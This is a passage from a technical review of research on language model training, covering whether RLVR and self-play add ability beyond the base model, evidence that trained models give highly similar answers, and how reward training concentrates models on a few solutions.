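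### Whether the solver goes beyond the base model

None of the gains above shows that a solver learned to solve problems the base model could not. The scores measure how often an attempt succeeds. A base model that solves a problem in one of ten attempts and a trained model that solves it in eight would get very different scores, although both can solve it.

Voting makes the solver less likely to improve much beyond the base model. The stored answer is always the one the solver already gives most often, so training mostly makes the solver more consistent. It could still improve over several rounds if practice on one kind of problem helped with another. An executor allows more improvement because it can reward a correct answer that the solver rarely finds, but the solver still has to find it at least once.

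Several results suggest that much of the gain came from ability the base model already had. In R-Zero, 5.5 of the 6.5 points gained came in the first round. Training on human-written problems with known answers gave almost the same average, 50.6 compared with 49.9, so the particular problems may have mattered little. This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that a Qwen model gained about as much from eight problems as from 2,048. Two models derived from Llama also gained less from R-Zero, 2.7 and 2.1 points.

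PasoDoble's coin-toss experiment is the most informative. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 24.6 after brief supervised fine-tuning to teach it the required format. Self-play raised the score to 38.3 with proper rewards and to 32.2 when a coin toss decided the rewards. More than half of the improvement therefore came without any information about which answers were right.

Some of the reported gains also depend on how the researchers tested the base model. Huang and colleagues give two starting scores for Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. R-Zero's final score of 55.5 is 18 points above one and 5 above the other. On GSM8K, they report 87.8 percent for the same base model, while Mishra reports 72.6. Zhang and colleagues found that base models did much worse without worked examples in the prompt, so they gave the base models four and the trained models none. Even on this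 stricter comparison, their 4-billion-parameter solver improved from 35.3 to 51.2. However, 6.3 points of that gain came from the initial fine-tuning, which used examples written by a larger model and checked by GPT-5 mini. PasoDoble did not clearly improve scores on the science questions in GPQA.

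## How varied the answers of trained models are

Researchers measure how varied a trained model's answers are by asking it the same question many times and comparing the results. They have found that the answers are very similar. The cause is harder to establish because a modern model learns in stages from web text, fine-tuning examples, preferences and rewards, and synthetic data can enter at any stage.

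### Open-ended requests

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 real requests that have many good answers, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They sampled 50 answers to each request from every model, at a temperature of 1, and reported detailed results for 25 models. In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

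Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests have similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a subject, and often a format, even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the answers there did repeat some ideas, but less than the raw scores suggest.

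The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers seemed to form two clusters, one of rivers and one of weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had a language model label the images. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and weavers in 13.6 percent, with some answers offering several metaphors. The models also produced 35 other images, including pickpockets and glaciers. The answers are still heavily concentrated, but the models can produce rarer ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt increased variety. Neither study collected human answers for comparison.

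### One-word answers from 105 models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asks models for single words, which a program can count without using embeddings. Each of 105 models answered most of the 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times. Oak made up 95 percent of the trees named, and hammer made up 95 percent of the tools. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of the total. When asked only to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

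Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed examples of the same categories around 2004, counting only the first item on each student's list.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer, average of 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| Oak as a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Orange as a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Effective number of answers, average of 14 categories | 2.2 | 8.9 |

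The last row gives each model one vote, so that eight repeats from one model don't count as agreement. The students had a slightly different task. They also came from a narrow group, but a broader group would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

Asking for something unusual makes the answers only somewhat more varied. In an earlier round with 44 models, the answers included 4 different fruits when the prompt asked for a fruit and 12 when it asked for an unusual one, but durian and rambutan made up 78 percent of the answers to the second prompt.

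### Where in training the sameness appears

The developers of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 published copies of their models saved after each stage of training, and Parikh gave the census to these copies. Between supervised fine-tuning and RLVR, the models go through preference training, which trains a model to favor the better-rated of two answers to the same request. The table shows the census results for an Olmo model with 32 billion parameters. Surprisal measures how improbable its answers are among those of the 105 models, and each additional bit means the answers are half as likely.

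| After this stage | Surprisal, in bits | Matches the most common answer | Picks "serendipity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.88 | 23% | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.44 | 54% | 14% |
| Preference training | 2.18 | 58% | 7% |
| RLVR | 2.15 | 57% | 2% |

Most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning. Some of that change reflects the model learning to answer at all, since a pretrained model may just continue the text. So Parikh also looked at the probabilities the pretrained model gave to about six popular answers in each category. The pretrained model already ranked the most common answer first in 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. Fine-tuning left that figure unchanged but gave the top-ranked answers a larger share of the probability.

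"Serendipity" is different, because the pretrained model never chose it in 199 attempts. Parikh searched the fine-tuning data and found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million examples. But some examples show a model using a simulated tool that returns random words, and the tool returned "serendipity" most often, 21 times. Synthetic data may have led the model to favor the word, but the evidence is a correlation, since Parikh did not remove the examples and retrain the model. Also, a smaller Olmo model never chose the word in 50 attempts at any stage.

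In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) changed the training data. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they planned to test. For four of those topics, the model favored one image. They then added one metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. When the added image was already the favored one, it rose to between 48 and 92 percent of the answers. When it was the sixth most common, it reached only 1 to 12 percent. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and 48 percent of the answers about time still compared it to a river.

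The preferences can appear even without fine-tuning. The pretrained Llama model gave varied completions when the prompt was only the start of a sentence introducing a metaphor about time. But 87 percent of its completions used a river when Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." before that text. Of the three pretrained models they tested, Qwen3 needed the least prompting to converge, possibly because its pretraining data contained more text resembling instructions and answers.

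They conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify sameness but not introduce it. Their results don't fully support the claim that it can't introduce sameness, because the model learned unlikely images like the sandwich when the example appeared five to seven times. Those repetitions made up less than 1 percent of the training set, and a teacher model that writes a million solutions can repeat its patterns far more often. Finding a preference in a pretrained model doesn't rule out synthetic data as its source either, because recent pretraining collections contain model-written text.

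### Learning from one model or several

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, varied only the source of the answers. They took about 15,000 questions with human answers and had models write new ones, using a single Llama model for one version of the data and four models from different companies for another. The table shows the results for a Llama student with 70 billion parameters, with source models of similar size. Perplexity measures how improbable the student's answers are under the original Llama model, so a low value means that they are close to what that model would have written.

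| Source of the training answers | Perplexity | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.15 | 75.8 | 0.955 |
| Four models | 1.26 | 77.4 | 0.955 |
| People | 2.41 | 80.6 | 0.970 |
| No fine-tuning | 1.20 | 78.1 | 0.952 |

Using four sources instead of one made the wording somewhat more varied but had no significant effect on how varied the meaning was. The meaning score compares sentences from answers to many different questions, so it mostly reflects the variety of the questions and would hardly change if the student always answered a particular question in the same way. The single source was the student itself, so some of the benefit of using four sources may have come from learning from other models rather than from the number of sources.

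Even so, this is a fair test of the data's effect, because the student and the questions stayed the same. The result suggests that the source of the answers influences how a student writes, and that using answers from more models removes only part of the difference from human writing. Length may explain some of that difference, since the human answers averaged 79 tokens and the synthetic ones 243.

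### Higher accuracy, smaller range

For reasoning problems, the usual measure of a model's range is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A problem that a model solves 5 percent of the time has a pass@64 of 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96 percent. If training lowers the 5 percent to zero, pass@64 also falls to zero. The average score can rise at the same time, as in this example with two problems:

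| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 98% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern when they compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and image problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

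With so many attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's reasoning on the 25 GSM8K problems it solved less than 5 percent of the time. For 24 of them, the model had produced at least one solution with sound reasoning.

Fine-tuning on a stronger teacher's solutions had the opposite effect. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed well ahead of the model it started from as the number of attempts increased. Synthetic data from a single teacher can therefore widen the range of problems a student can solve, even if the student's answers all follow the same style.

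### Replies to the finding

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports the same pattern for two smaller Qwen models, so the measurement seems sound. The dispute is mainly about what the pattern means and how it depends on training length. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that RLVR can narrow a model's range at first by reinforcing familiar solutions, but that prolonged training can widen it.

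Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that longer training did harm. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through the MATH training problems. On two harder tests, pass@1 rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent between the fifth pass and the last, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. The two accounts may be compatible, since repeating one set of problems differs from training on new ones. If so, a larger supply of new problems could help keep a model's answers varied, though this experiment didn't test that.

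Chen and colleagues also explain why pass@256 can fall even if RLVR teaches a model something new. A problem that a model solves once in eight attempts has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. More training on it can't raise that figure but can shift probability away from other solutions. They found that some problems the model had failed on all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests.

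*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses among problems like Problem B, which the original model solves only occasionally. Evidence from inside the models is mixed. According to *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), RLVR changes which outputs a model favors but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features (patterns of activity linked to reasoning) that emerged during training. Both could be right if RLVR mostly changes how much a model uses its existing abilities and adds a few new ones.

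### Counting different correct solutions

A model can have a perfect pass@k while always giving the same correct solution. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, therefore used Countdown, a number puzzle for which a program can list every solution. For example, a player can make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 or as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9. They tested a 3-billion-parameter model at several points during RLVR, with 320 attempts at each of 150 puzzles.

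| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The model found more solutions at first, largely because it was learning the required answer format, but stopped finding most of them as its accuracy rose. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation for types of solution that the model now rarely tried, the share of attempts that reached a correct solution of that type rose from 1.8 to 21.2 percent. The model could still complete many of these solutions, but it had mostly stopped starting them. Another model, trained by supervised fine-tuning instead, found more than twice as many of the possible solutions.

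d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, extended the idea to five kinds of task, including programming, algebra and coloring a graph so that connected points have different colors. Their checker determines both whether an answer is correct and which solution it represents. They measure variety by the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions:

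1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …),

where each q is one solution's share of the correct answers. Two equally common solutions give 0.5, and a 90 to 10 split gives 0.18. Unlike pass@k, this measure doesn't rise just because the model is right more often.

The variety of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across five tasks and three versions of RLVR. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way. Afterward, it did so for as few as 22.

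Leading models also gave highly concentrated answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each of 128 graph-coloring problems eight times. All 1,024 attempts were correct, but the eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colorings on average. Even 512 attempts at each programming problem found less than 2 percent of the possible solutions. These tests covered only finished models, so they don't show that RLVR caused the concentration.

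### How rewards concentrate answers

RLVR gives every correct solution the same reward, yet one of them comes to dominate the model's answers. Suppose a model gives correct solution A on 30 percent of its attempts and correct solution B on 10 percent. A will be missing from 6 percent of groups of eight attempts, and B from 43 percent. Training can reinforce only the solutions that appear, so it reinforces A more often. This makes A more common and B more likely to be missing from the next group.

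Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame the training objective instead. They argue that common RLVR methods implicitly minimize reverse KL divergence, a measure of mismatch that penalizes a model more for giving answers outside a target distribution than for leaving out part of it. But when two solutions are equally good, reverse KL is lowest when the model uses both equally, because it includes a term that rewards randomness. Standard RLVR leaves that term out, so any split between the two solutions earns the same reward, and the feedback from sampling seems the better explanation. Li and colleagues' remedy, which pushes a model to spread probability over all the good attempts in a group, still raised solution quality on a set of optimization problems from 40.1 to 43.9 percent.

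A task without any language provides the clearest evidence that this narrowing doesn't require training data. In *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a program to move across a square with four equally rewarding areas. With a common RLVR algorithm, the program went to the same area every time. When they divided each reward by the number of nearby endpoints in the same group of attempts, it went to each area 24 to 26 percent of the time.

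d'Aliberti and colleagues address the feedback with replay. Their method saves one example of each correct solution the model finds during training and then trains on all the saved solutions equally, however often each one came up. Across five tasks and three model sizes, replay generally improved both accuracy and variety. For the smallest model, the version that worked best raised pass@8 by 90 percent over a standard RLVR method and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions, although it also used a different reward objective.

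Replay adds training updates, which could themselves improve accuracy. To isolate the effect of treating solutions equally, the researchers also replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them. Overall accuracy was about the same, but equal treatment preserved more variety. The method can't recover a solution that the model never finds.

### Which causes have the best support

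Pretraining seems to supply many of the favorites. Pretrained models already ranked popular answers highly in the census, and Fortier and colleagues brought out strong preferences with a prompt alone. Word frequency doesn't explain these favorites well, because the models' top answer was also the most frequent word in large text collections in only 14 of Parikh's 96 categories. Later training also made a large difference, since two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits in the census.

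Supervised fine-tuning brings the largest visible change, but comparing models before and after fine-tuning can't separate the effect of synthetic data from the effect of learning to answer questions. Experiments by Schaffelder and Gatt and by Fortier and colleagues do isolate the effect of the data, and together they show that the answers used for fine-tuning affect wording and can make a model's most common ideas even more common. But Schaffelder and Gatt started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, and Fortier and colleagues used only about a thousand examples. A stronger test would fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on human answers and another on synthetic answers of the same length, then sample both many times on the same questions.

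Preference training caused little further loss of variety in the Olmo models, but fine-tuning had already concentrated the answers, so there was less variety left to remove. Parikh also cites a study that attributes the main loss to preference training. For reasoning, the evidence is strongest that the reward process affects variety, because researchers have changed that process while keeping the problems the same and seen variety change as a result.

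### When concentration matters

Concentration does no harm when a question has one right answer and the model gives it. In the two-problem example, the trained model is also better for someone who asks only once, because it is right 47.5 percent of the time instead of 27.5 percent.

The loss matters mainly for hard problems where a program can reliably check many attempts and pick out a correct one, as it can for code and formal proofs. Given 64 attempts, the model before training would solve Problem B about 96 percent of the time, while the trained model would never solve it. The earlier model's rare correct answers would usually not help in a majority vote, because an answer that appears in 5 percent of attempts wins only if the wrong answers are widely scattered.

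Varied answers also help when the task changes. D'Aliberti and colleagues took eight answers from each model and then removed an option from the task, such as a color or an ingredient. For models trained with replay, at least one of the eight answers was more likely to still work.

Narrow output can spread if a model prone to it generates training data for other models or teaches them, because its habits then enter their training data. Developers can recover some variety without retraining the model. In the census, 22 of 25 models gave less conventional answers with their reasoning mode turned off, and average surprisal rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that combining answers from two models covered more correct solutions than either model alone, because the models produced different ones.
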